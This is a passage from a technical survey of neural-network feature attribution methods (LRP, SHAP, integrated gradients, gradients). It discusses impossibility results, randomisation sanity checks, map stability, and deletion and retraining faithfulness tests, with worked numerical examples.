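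The theorem does not apply to other LRP rules, but their scores do not reliably predict the effect of interventions either. At the input (1, 1), the z⁺ rule gives scores of (0.5, 0.5) for both network B and the linear model 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Blackening one pixel lowers the linear model's output by 0.5 but does not change network B's.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is an exception for small enough changes, where it can always distinguish an output that is sensitive to a feature from one that is not. Linear models are also an exception, since they violate the fourth premise. For larger changes in other models, the remaining option is to run the model on many changed inputs. If the output can never change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs can test, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a 5% change in ten watermark pixels moves the output by more than 1%. The number of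 runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this won't work for a whole photograph.

The theorem considers the worst case, and training may produce only well-behaved models. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this objection with a calculation for the simple models axⁿ − x, where a is a normally distributed random number. At x = 1, and for a certain range of baselines, a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope in 25–50% of cases.

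They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 examples from each dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether the scores predicted which direction would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for slightly altered inputs, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to chance.

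The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the experiments changed single pixels, while people usually read a heatmap by region. A region can matter even if none of its pixels does alone. The results for tables are hard to dismiss on these grounds, because each feature, such as an entry in a credit application, has its own meaning.

### Recourse and robustness

One might read an attribution map as advice about recourse, which is a change within a person's reach that would give them the answer they want. The person would raise features with positive scores and lower those with negative ones. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no method can guarantee both that its advice provides recourse and that similar people receive similar advice.

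An attribution method is recourse sensitive if its scores, taken together as a direction, point towards an input that is within reach and good enough, whenever one exists. It is robust if its scores change continuously with the input. For every reasonable way of defining "good enough" in terms of the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

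Consider f(x) = x², and suppose a user can move x by up to 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving right works from any x ≥ −0.25, and moving left works from any x ≤ 0.25. So a score whose sign shows which way to move must be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If the score changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though both directions would work. The same limits hold for |x|, which a network with two ReLU units can compute.

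This result applies to any method that returns one list of scores for each input, including LRP. In this example, SmoothGrad gives 2x, which is continuous but equals 0 at x = 0, so it doesn't indicate which way to move there. Counterfactual explanations, by contrast, always provide recourse but are discontinuous at x = 0, where their advice switches from "left" to "right".

Fokkema and colleagues also describe a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods all produced flat maps with no useful direction, although darkening the background would have made the picture acceptable. When the person and the background are equally bright, either lightening or darkening the background increases the contrast, just as x² increases in both directions from 0.

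The conflict between robustness and advice that works disappears if the model's set of acceptable inputs is convex, because every input then has a single nearest acceptable input, which moves continuously with it. Few networks have such a simple set. Another remedy is to report all the directions that work instead of one. Where the conflict remains, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness, since it matters more to users that advice works than that it resembles the advice given for similar inputs.

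### Attribution without the axioms

Since completeness is behind much of the trouble, one could drop it and start again. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They show that any complete and linear method that also satisfies the null-player axiom gives the scores

∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x′) + remainder

for a smooth function, where x′ is the baseline. If the scores also depend continuously on the model in a suitable sense, the remainder is at most proportional to the function's greatest curvature and the number of pixels. For a linear function it is zero. They conclude that such methods behave like gradient times input, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had observed for several specific methods.

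This conclusion seems too strong for ReLU networks. Their output functions bend sharply where units switch on or off, and smoothing these bends only replaces them with very high curvature, so the bound on the remainder becomes useless. In the two-pixel example, gradient times input gives (0, 0) and integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5), so the remainder is the entire integrated gradients map.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity and build a new framework from simple indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it. The user first decides what score each feature should get for such a function. Sums of indicator functions can approximate any continuous model on a bounded set of inputs, so adding up their scores gives scores for the model. Each resulting score is always a weighted sum, in some cases a weighted average, of the model's outputs over possible inputs.

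With one natural choice of weights, the first pixel's score in a two-pixel image is

score₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy,

the average output when someone fixes the first pixel and lets the other take every brightness from 0 to 1. This is the expectation that Chattopadhyay and colleagues use in their average causal effect, before they subtract its baseline. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), each pixel scores 1. Blackening the first pixel would reduce its own score to 0.5, so the difference between the two scores correctly gives the average effect of that intervention.

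A single score is harder to interpret. As with RISE, a pixel that the network ignored would get a positive score, here 0.83, which is the average output over all images. Users of the framework must also choose the weights, much as users of path methods must choose a baseline. ReLU networks have an exact formula, but it sums one term per linear region, and a deep network can have far too many regions for this to be practical.

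### LRP and leave-one-out in transformers

Leave-one-out on a language model takes one run per token, so LRP would save a great deal of computation if it gave similar scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it does. The paper first examines AttnLRP's rule for products, which gives each factor half the relevance. At (2, 3, 4), the product x₁x₂x₃ is 24, and the rule gives (6, 6, 12) if a network computes it as (x₁x₂)x₃ but (12, 6, 6) if the network computes it as x₁(x₂x₃). The scores differ even though the function is the same, so the rule lacks implementation invariance. The leave-one-out effects are (24, 24, 24) in both networks, because setting any factor to 0 makes the output 0.

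The same thing can happen in an attention layer. The layer multiplies two matrices to match tokens with one another, then multiplies the result by a third matrix, the values, which holds the information that tokens pass on. Without the softmax between these steps, the order of multiplication does not affect the output. You et al. trained a small network of this kind on handwritten digits and computed it in both orders. The two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, where implementation invariance would require 1. Their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both orders, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so implementation invariance does not ensure agreement with interventions. Ordinary transformers have this softmax, so they cannot be tested directly in this way.

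The realistic model was BERT, a 12-layer language model, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The experiment compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older variant that treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the values. The SST dataset has short texts and IMDB has longer ones. The table also includes attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights across layers and ignores the rest of the network.

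| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

You et al. attribute much of the gap on SST to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on a linear approximation that can miss the large effect of removing a token. To find which layers were responsible, they replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in only some layers. On SST, switching the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the result for switching all twelve. Switching only the first five raised it to 0.26. They conclude that the middle and later layers matter most, but the IMDB results support this only weakly. On IMDB, switching the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and no combination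 exceeded 0.30.

These correlations are far lower than most of those that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reported for relevance patching. But their patches came from very similar prompts, while leave-one-out hides a token completely, which is a larger change and may produce an input unlike the training data.

A map can agree poorly with leave-one-out without being faulty. You and colleagues also removed tokens cumulatively, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and measured the gap between the resulting outputs. A larger gap means that the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones. On IMDB, where they removed tokens in blocks of 16, the gap was 6.4 for AttnLRP and 6.8 for CP-LRP, but only 3.1 for leave-one-out. This is probably because long reviews often repeat their verdict. Hiding one negative word then changes the output little, so leave-one-out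 gives a low score to each of the words that together decide the answer.

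## Whether maps depend on what the network has learned

A map is hard to defend if it would look the same for a network with random weights, even if it agrees with leave-one-out. A map should change when the computation it explains changes and stay the same otherwise. Researchers test the first requirement by destroying what a network has learned, and the second by making changes that hardly affect the output.

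### Randomising weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the maps from before and after. In the main version of this parameter-randomisation test, they replaced the weights in stages, from the output layer down towards the pixels. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier of ImageNet photographs. A map that does not change under this test cannot help anyone find faults in what the network has learned.

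"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tests networks trained on digit and clothing images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Maps from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, was reported to show no change however many layers had random weights. After training on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept these maps identical for the early layers, so the first result was overstated. In their own tests, however, guided backpropagation still gave the same map after they randomised the last layer.

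Integrated gradients and gradient times input still produced maps with a visible outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. Adebayo and colleagues also measured the rank correlation with the original map, which compares the order of the pixels by score. It stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to zero almost at once when they included the signs.

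This happens because both methods multiply by the pixel values. Suppose three pixels have values 0, 0.1 and 1, and their gradients change from (2, −1, 1) to (−1, 1, −2). Gradient times input changes from (0, −0.1, 1) to (0, 0.1, −2). In a heatmap of absolute values, the pixels rank in the same order both times, even though the third pixel has changed from evidence for the class to evidence against it.

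An untrained network can also produce a plausible map by tracing edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a single convolutional layer that applies one 3-by-3 filter across the image, followed by ReLUs and a sum. In a uniform part of the image, all the units are on or all are off, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, some units are on and others off, so the gradient differs from the gradient around it. The map therefore shows the edges whatever the filter has learned, and viewers who expect to see a bird will see one in those edges.

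### Why positive relevance loses the class

Sixt and colleagues extended the test to LRP and related methods. Their finding that z⁺ maps hardly depend on the later layers follows largely from matrix multiplication. For each layer, write the shares of relevance that the z⁺ rule passes down as a matrix Z, with one column per upper unit and one row per lower unit. No share is negative, and each column sums to 1. If r is the relevance at the top, the map is

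Z₁Z₂ … Zₙ r.

Take two units per layer, and suppose for simplicity that every layer has the same shares:

Z = [0.8 0.3; 0.2 0.7],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first upper unit sends 80% of its relevance to the first lower unit and 20% to the second. The second upper unit sends 30% and 70%. The explanation of class 1 starts with the relevance (1, 0) and that of class 2 with (0, 1).

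| Layers passed | Relevance for class 1 | Relevance for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| 3 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.525, 0.475) |
| 10 | (0.6004, 0.3996) | (0.5994, 0.4006) |

The difference between the classes halves with every layer, and both maps approach (0.6, 0.4). The columns of the product can only move closer together, because each is a weighted average of the columns one step earlier. In the limit, the product has rank 1, so all its columns are multiples of one vector c. Any relevance at the top then gives a multiple of c at the pixels, so the output layer can change only the map's scale or sign. Heatmap software usually removes the scale.

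Sixt and colleagues prove this for any sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit, provided that the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. A real network has a finite number of layers, so it matters how quickly this happens. In a simulation using random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, the columns agreed to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow this down because distant parts of the image share few units.

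The vector c still depends on the image and on the layers nearest the pixels. A z⁺ map can therefore show what those layers respond to in an image, even if it shows little about why the network chose one class over another.

Negative shares can prevent the convergence. Suppose that under LRP-0 one upper unit passes down the shares (2, −1) and the other (3, −2), and that the relevances for the two classes start as (1, 0) and (0, 1). After one such layer, they are (2, −1) and (3, −2). After a second identical layer, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1) again, because the negative shares undo the mixing.

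### Tests on trained classifiers

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, using 200 validation images. With the weights unchanged, they first compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local averages and patterns of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. Randomising the weights from the top down split the methods into the same two groups.

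Their other measure tracks the convergence directly. They replaced the relevance at one layer with two random vectors, passed both down and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. LRP-0 and DeepLIFT did not converge. The other methods with modified backward passes reached at least 0.99, although LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. This weaker convergence came with noisier maps. Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity for z⁺ was above 0.999999.

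LRP-0 avoids this convergence because it equals gradient times input in these networks, and gradients contain both signs. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other through negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. Including some negative relevance is not enough to prevent convergence, since LRP-αβ converged with the common setting α = 2 and β = 1. PatternAttribution, which did not highlight the faint cat in the digit experiment, also converged, though the evidence for this is mainly empirical and comes from a single set of learned patterns.

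The problem was easy to overlook because most photographs in these collections show one object. A map that marks the object looks right for the correct class, and few people would ask for the map of an absent class. Sixt and colleagues also accept that class insensitivity may do little harm in some applications. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local features may be enough evidence, and nothing else in the scan suggests a competing class.

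### Composite and contrastive LRP

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already noticed that LRP's maps for a network's top three classes were nearly identical, and that a map for ten randomly chosen classes looked nearly the same as these. They attributed this to the ReLUs and max-pooling layers, which let relevance reach the same units whichever class one explains. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and LRP-0 supports their view because its relevance reaches the same units without converging.

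Contrastive LRP, the remedy that Gu and colleagues propose, subtracts a map for everything except the class:

R_contrast = max(0, R − R_rest).

One way to compute R_rest is to spread the class's score evenly over all the other classes and propagate it down. Another is to reverse the signs of the weights into the class's output unit. In the two-unit example, subtracting the map for class 2 from the map for class 1 after three layers leaves (0.125, −0.125), and setting the negative value to zero gives (0.125, 0). This correctly identifies the first pixel, but after ten layers the remaining difference is only 0.001.

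Sixt and colleagues answer, correctly, that subtraction does not remove the convergence, but a small difference can still carry information about the class if it exceeds the rounding error. After subtraction, however, the map no longer divides the output among the pixels. R and R_rest have the same total when relevance is conserved, so their difference sums to zero before the negative values are removed.

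A composite of LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ below them produces maps for VGG-16 that change with the weights, though mainly in the strength of coarse regions. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite did not prevent convergence across the whole image on ResNet-50. This network averages its last feature maps over a 7-by-7 grid before its only fully connected layer, so LRP-0 gives every position in the grid the same pattern of gradients. The grid is so small that a few 3-by-3 convolutions can mix relevance from all positions.

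### The case against the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defend the methods that fail randomisation tests. Several of these researchers had helped to develop LRP. When they blurred the highest-scoring regions of ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified the regions that mattered to the output much better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients did. Yet both score poorly on randomisation tests.

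One reason is that the randomisation test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.05 and C is 0.001. Identical maps give 1, while two unrelated maps give 0.001/0.101, or about 0.01. A method that returned random numbers would therefore look highly sensitive to the network's weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so their low similarity after randomisation may partly reflect this.

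The other reason is that a network with randomized upper layers still shares its lower layers with the original. If those layers ignore a lake's surface, no upper layers can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a bound for one unit with random weights and two equally large groups of inputs. If one group's activations are at least ten times as large as the other's, their formula gives at most about a 3% chance that the stronger group contributes a positive amount and the weaker group contributes even more.

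In ResNets, skip connections also carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values. LRP's map barely changed, which seems right because the network's outputs had changed little.

The choice of task also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these tasks, maps from trained networks looked different from maps from random networks, and both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed the sanity check.

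Binder and colleagues still accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They would use the test only to check whether it does, not to rank the methods that pass. This limit is persuasive. Under it, guided backpropagation still fails at the last layer, but the test no longer supports the argument that a noisier map is better.

The reply is weaker against the criticism that the maps are insensitive to class. Comparing the maps for a cat and a dog does not involve random weights, so damage to the network cannot explain why they match. The two classes share the same lower layers, which explains some similarity but hardly near identity. Maps that are insensitive to class can also do well on occlusion tests, because in a photograph with one object, a map that marks the object will find the important regions even if it would look the same for any other class. The z⁺ rule may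 therefore help show where the network found an object, but explaining why it answered "cat" rather than "dog" requires another method.

The problem persists in newer variants. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps from SplitLRP, an LRP variant, before and after. The rank correlation was about 1.00, and the similarity of edge directions in the two maps was about 0.99.

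### Repairing the test

SSIM for the same SplitLRP maps was only about 0.45–0.56, so the choice of similarity measure can decide whether a method passes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism and uses rank correlation and edge directions instead. However, it ranks absolute scores, which hide the sign reversal in gradient times input.

Cosine similarity is misleading for maps without negative scores. The maps (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.92, although they rank the pixels in opposite order. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found this effect in a vision transformer with a built-in attribution map. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity was still 0.963, but the rank correlation between image patches was negative. The overlap between the top tenth of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. This problem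 applies less to the cosine values from Sixt and colleagues, whose calculations started from random relevances of both signs.

Binder and colleagues suggest comparing only the pixels that the unrandomised layers respond to, and leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. They admit that these changes depend on the architecture, whereas the original test worked for any network. Randomising the layers from the input upwards might avoid some of their objections, because it removes the strong activations that would otherwise remain.

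Passing any version of the test is still weak evidence, since a program that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the test to Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, and found that the maps collapsed once the randomisation included the layers that read the input. The paper calls this result necessary for trustworthy maps but not proof of scientific validity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise notes that a method can pass both the weight test and the label test and still be uninformative.

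### Maps that move when the output does not

Maps can also change when they should not. The shifted-pixel experiment of Kindermans and colleagues is one check for this. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, treats any change in the map as unwanted sensitivity. This is too strict when the map changes only because the user did not shift the baseline.

For several gradient-based methods, other researchers have found small changes to an image that substantially alter the map but not the predicted class. A person may not notice these changes. Sixt and colleagues cite work by Viering and co-authors, who could also alter Grad-CAM's maps at will by making only slight changes to the network's architecture. An auditor should therefore be cautious about heatmaps from a company that controls both the network and the images.

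Bhusal and colleagues connect the instability to curvature, the rate at which a function's slope changes. For a one-layer network f(x) = H(w · x), the gradient map is the slope H′ times the weights, and for two images x and x′ they derive

‖map(x′) − map(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

Low curvature therefore guarantees a stable map, but there is no useful guarantee where the function bends sharply. For example, min(1, x₁ + x₂) bends sharply where the total brightness is 1. Moving from (0.5, 0.49) to (0.5, 0.51) raises the output only from 0.99 to 1 but changes the gradient map from (1, 1) to (0, 0).

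Integrated gradients hardly changes, going from (0.5, 0.49) to about (0.495, 0.505), even though its bound also contains the curvature and would be just as useless here. Sharp bends therefore allow instability but don't force it. The gradient map is correct in both cases because the slope has changed. Its instability comes from the network, so a different attribution method can avoid it only by measuring something other than the slope.

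### Measuring and training for stability

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) aim to separate the weaknesses of attribution methods from those of networks. Earlier measures compared an image's map with the maps of nearby images, even if the network's outputs for those images were very different, in which case the maps ought to differ too. In one of the paper's examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel led to misclassification in about half the cases, and noise of up to 0.06 in 85%.

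They therefore count an image x̃ as similar to x only if it meets two conditions:

|f(x̃) − f(x)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ,

where f is the logit of the predicted class. A generative model, trained separately for each original image, produces the similar images, and the robustness score is the average distance between their maps and the original map. Kiourti and colleagues compared a well-trained and a badly trained network on each of three image collections. An older measure ranked the attribution methods differently for the two networks, while the new one always gave the same order.

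The methods may be ranked consistently but still incorrectly. The experiments allowed logits to differ by up to 5, which is a generous definition of similar outputs. The score also uses plain distances between maps, so halving every value in a method's maps would make the method appear twice as robust, and a method that returned a blank map for every image would get a perfect score. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but the worst at predicting the effect of removing pixels, while integrated gradients and gradient times input showed the reverse pattern. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether robustness and faithfulness conflict, and the blank map example shows why robustness should not be pursued alone.

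Bhusal and colleagues try to make the network smoother instead. The adversarial training described earlier also made their maps more stable when they added noise to the images, but less stable relative to the change in the output. To correct this, they blurred the feature maps after the first block of layers during training. The table shows the instability of gradient maps relative to the change in the logits, so lower values are better. ImageNette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

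| Training | Fashion-MNIST: accuracy / instability | CIFAR-10: accuracy / instability | ImageNette: accuracy / instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% / 11.03 | 90.9% / 2.33 | 96.3% / 2.74 |
| Adversarial | 79.9% / 13.12 | 80.5% / 2.55 | 70.8% / 2.88 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% / 11.77 | 80.8% / 2.54 | 66.6% / 2.77 |

Blurring recovered much of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none on CIFAR-10, and ordinary training still gave the lowest instability on all three. Blurring further improved stability under image noise, but accuracy on ImageNette fell by almost 30 percentage points, a loss few users would accept for a steadier heatmap. The experiments covered only convolutional networks and two gradient-based methods, so they do not show whether the same training would help with transformers or with LRP.

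## Faithfulness: deleting the highlighted pixels

An attribution map can respond to every change in a network's weights and still mark the wrong pixels. The most common test for this is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and see whether the network's output falls. This test is itself an intervention, so the map's credibility depends on the kind of experiment the map was supposed to replace.

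### Agreement and validity

*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni et al., 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is agreement with what people expect to see. A heatmap that marks a tumour is plausible, but if the network ignores the tumour, the heatmap is unfaithful and may give doctors a false sense of security.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. It has two conditions:

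- Agreement: for every intervention in the family, the change in output that the scores predict differs from the observed change by at most ξ.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the altered inputs, either by including such inputs or by regularising the model's response to them.

At (1, 1, 1), the function f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4x₃ outputs 1.4. With a black baseline, its Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) and its leave-one-out effects are (0, 0, 0.4). If the family contains only the removal of single pixels, the leave-one-out effects are exact and the Shapley values are wrong by 0.5 for each of the first two pixels. If the family contains only the removal of the first two pixels together, the output falls by 1, which matches the sum of their Shapley values, while their leave-one-out effects sum to 0. With a tolerance of 0.1, the leave-one-out map is therefore faithful only to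 the first family, and the Shapley map only to the second.

Madsen and colleagues meet the validity condition by design. They trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct text in which a mask token had replaced randomly chosen tokens, so masked text resembles its training data. They score a token by how much the output drops when the mask replaces it. This is the leave-one-out effect, so the scores automatically match the effect of deleting a single token, and only deleting several tokens would test them. Most image classifiers are not trained on masked inputs, and deletion tests on them rarely meet the validity condition.

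### Pixel flipping and deletion curves

As *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) recounts, the first test of this kind was pixel flipping, which Bach and colleagues applied to LRP maps of handwritten digits. They switched pixels between black and white in order of relevance and observed the classifier's output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs by replacing small regions. They summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve:

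AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], averaged over images,

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and k runs from 0 to L. A larger area means that the output fell sooner.

Petsiuk and colleagues popularised a pair of curves. The deletion curve records the output as the highest-scoring pixels disappear, and the insertion curve records it as they return to an empty image. *LAYER* (2025), which scores layers of tissue in medical images, computes the area under either curve as

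AUC = (1/K) Σₖ ½(oₖ₋₁ + oₖ),

where oₖ is the output after k of K steps. A good map should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area. The table shows both for the three-pixel function.

| Scores | Order of pixels | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1, 2, 3 | 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1.4 | 0.90 |
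| Leave-one-out | 3, 1, 2 | 1.4, 1, 1, 0 | 0.90 | 0, 0.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 0.83 |

The Shapley values do better on both curves. But after one deletion, the leave-one-out order has lowered the output to 1 and the Shapley order has not lowered it at all, so leave-one-out would score better if the test stopped there.

Both curves depend only on the order of the scores, so a map of (500, 400, 1) would do exactly as well here as the Shapley values, even though its predictions are absurd. Deletion tests are therefore much weaker than the agreement condition, and they do not check whether the scores add up to the right total.

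The sign of the output also matters when a single output distinguishes two classes, because a negative value then indicates the second class. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026), which applies LRP to transformers for brain recordings, multiplies relevance by the sign of the output before ranking the electrodes.

### The early results for LRP

Samek and colleagues tested 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet and two sets of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places. They replaced the 100 highest-scoring nine-by-nine-pixel regions, 15.7% of each image, with random colours. LRP had the largest area on all three collections. Deconvolution, an older method that passes signals backward and discards the negative ones, came second. Sensitivity maps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that the classifier's gradients were unreliable for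 SUN397 because it had been trained on MIT Places.

Several of these researchers had developed LRP. They correctly point out that the test doesn't use conservation and so doesn't favour their method by construction, but they compared it only with weak alternatives. Their sensitivity maps used the size of the gradient without its sign, so a region that counted against the class could rank first. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP did not yet exist. The results are good evidence that LRP beat unsigned gradients on the networks of 2015, but little evidence of how it compares with later methods.

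The area also depends on the network. When Samek and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, the area for its heatmaps rose along with its accuracy. Arrighi and colleagues found that maps were more faithful for networks trained to place images of the same class close together than for networks trained in the standard way to predict the class. A faithfulness score therefore can't be carried over from one network to another, even for the same attribution method.

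### When the output falls for the wrong reason

Deleting pixels creates off-manifold images, and the output may fall because the image has become unnatural. Suppose that a network computes

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 10 · ReLU(0.2 − x₂)

and that x₂ is at least 0.4 in every real image. The second pixel then has no influence on any real image. At (1, 0.8), the output is 1. Blackening the first pixel lowers it to 0, but blackening the second lowers it to −1, so a deletion test rewards a map that ranks the irrelevant pixel first.

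Samek and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using random colours, repeating each test ten times and comparing every method with a random deletion order. The comparison helps because random deletions also produce unnatural images, but it isn't enough if some orders make the images more unnatural than others, as in the example.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). ROAR scores the pixels of every image in the dataset, replaces a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones with a constant, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the map found the important pixels, accuracy should drop. In the example, the new network would have seen black second pixels in training, so only the loss of the first pixel would lower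 its accuracy.

Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method and share of removed pixels. They also checked the procedure on artificial data with a ranking that placed the informative features last. Accuracy after retraining stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and removal reached the informative ones.

Several popular methods did about as well as a random ranking. Later tests on CIFAR-10 were similarly unfavourable. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed, if integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values) had chosen the pixels. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did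 poorly and notes that satisfying axioms had not helped it. That comparison took 120 training runs, covering eight methods and five shares of removed pixels with three repetitions. Repeating it on ImageNet would have required too much computation.

### What retraining measures

A map explains one network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of new networks trained after the highlighted pixels are removed. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that the result therefore indicates which features matter in the dataset rather than which ones the original network used. For example, if the network is f = x₁ and the second pixel always equals the first, the map (1, 0) is correct. But when the first pixel is removed, a new network can learn to use the second, so accuracy stays the same and the correct map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues themselves note that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is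 removed.

An incorrect map can also pass the retraining test. Suppose a network recognises boats by the water around them, but the map marks the boats. A new network trained on images with the boats deleted may well be less accurate, and the map would then pass.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that retrained networks can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a map traces the outline of each boat, the deleted area is boat-shaped, and the new network can recognise the class from that shape. A precise map would then look worse than a vague one.

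### Filling the holes

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that such leaks through the shape of the deleted area strongly affect the results. Its alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the deleted pixels hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours, which may also be missing, and adds a little noise. For a single row of pixels with values 0.2, ?, ?, 0.8, requiring each missing pixel to equal the average of its two neighbours gives 0.4 and 0.6. The original network then classifies the filled image, so the method tests the network being explained and requires no retraining.

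ROAD makes the images less unnatural, but it still turns a large hole into a smooth patch that few photographs contain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD also have a persistent bias towards blurry maps. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, so any improvement in its score must come from the test. This effect had already appeared in the CIFAR-10 study that found no drop until 70%. Its researchers suspected that Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations had done best because their maps were smooth, and when they smoothed their own method's maps, they got similar results.

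Redundancy between neighbouring pixels probably explains much of this. Suppose four pixels form two identical pairs, (a, a, b, b), and the label depends on both a and b. If a scattered map highlights one pixel from each pair, deleting those pixels doesn't reduce a new network's accuracy, because both values remain. If a blurry map highlights the first pair instead, deleting it removes a entirely. Only the blurry map then appears to have found important pixels, although half the pixels were deleted in both cases.

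### Changing the objects in a game

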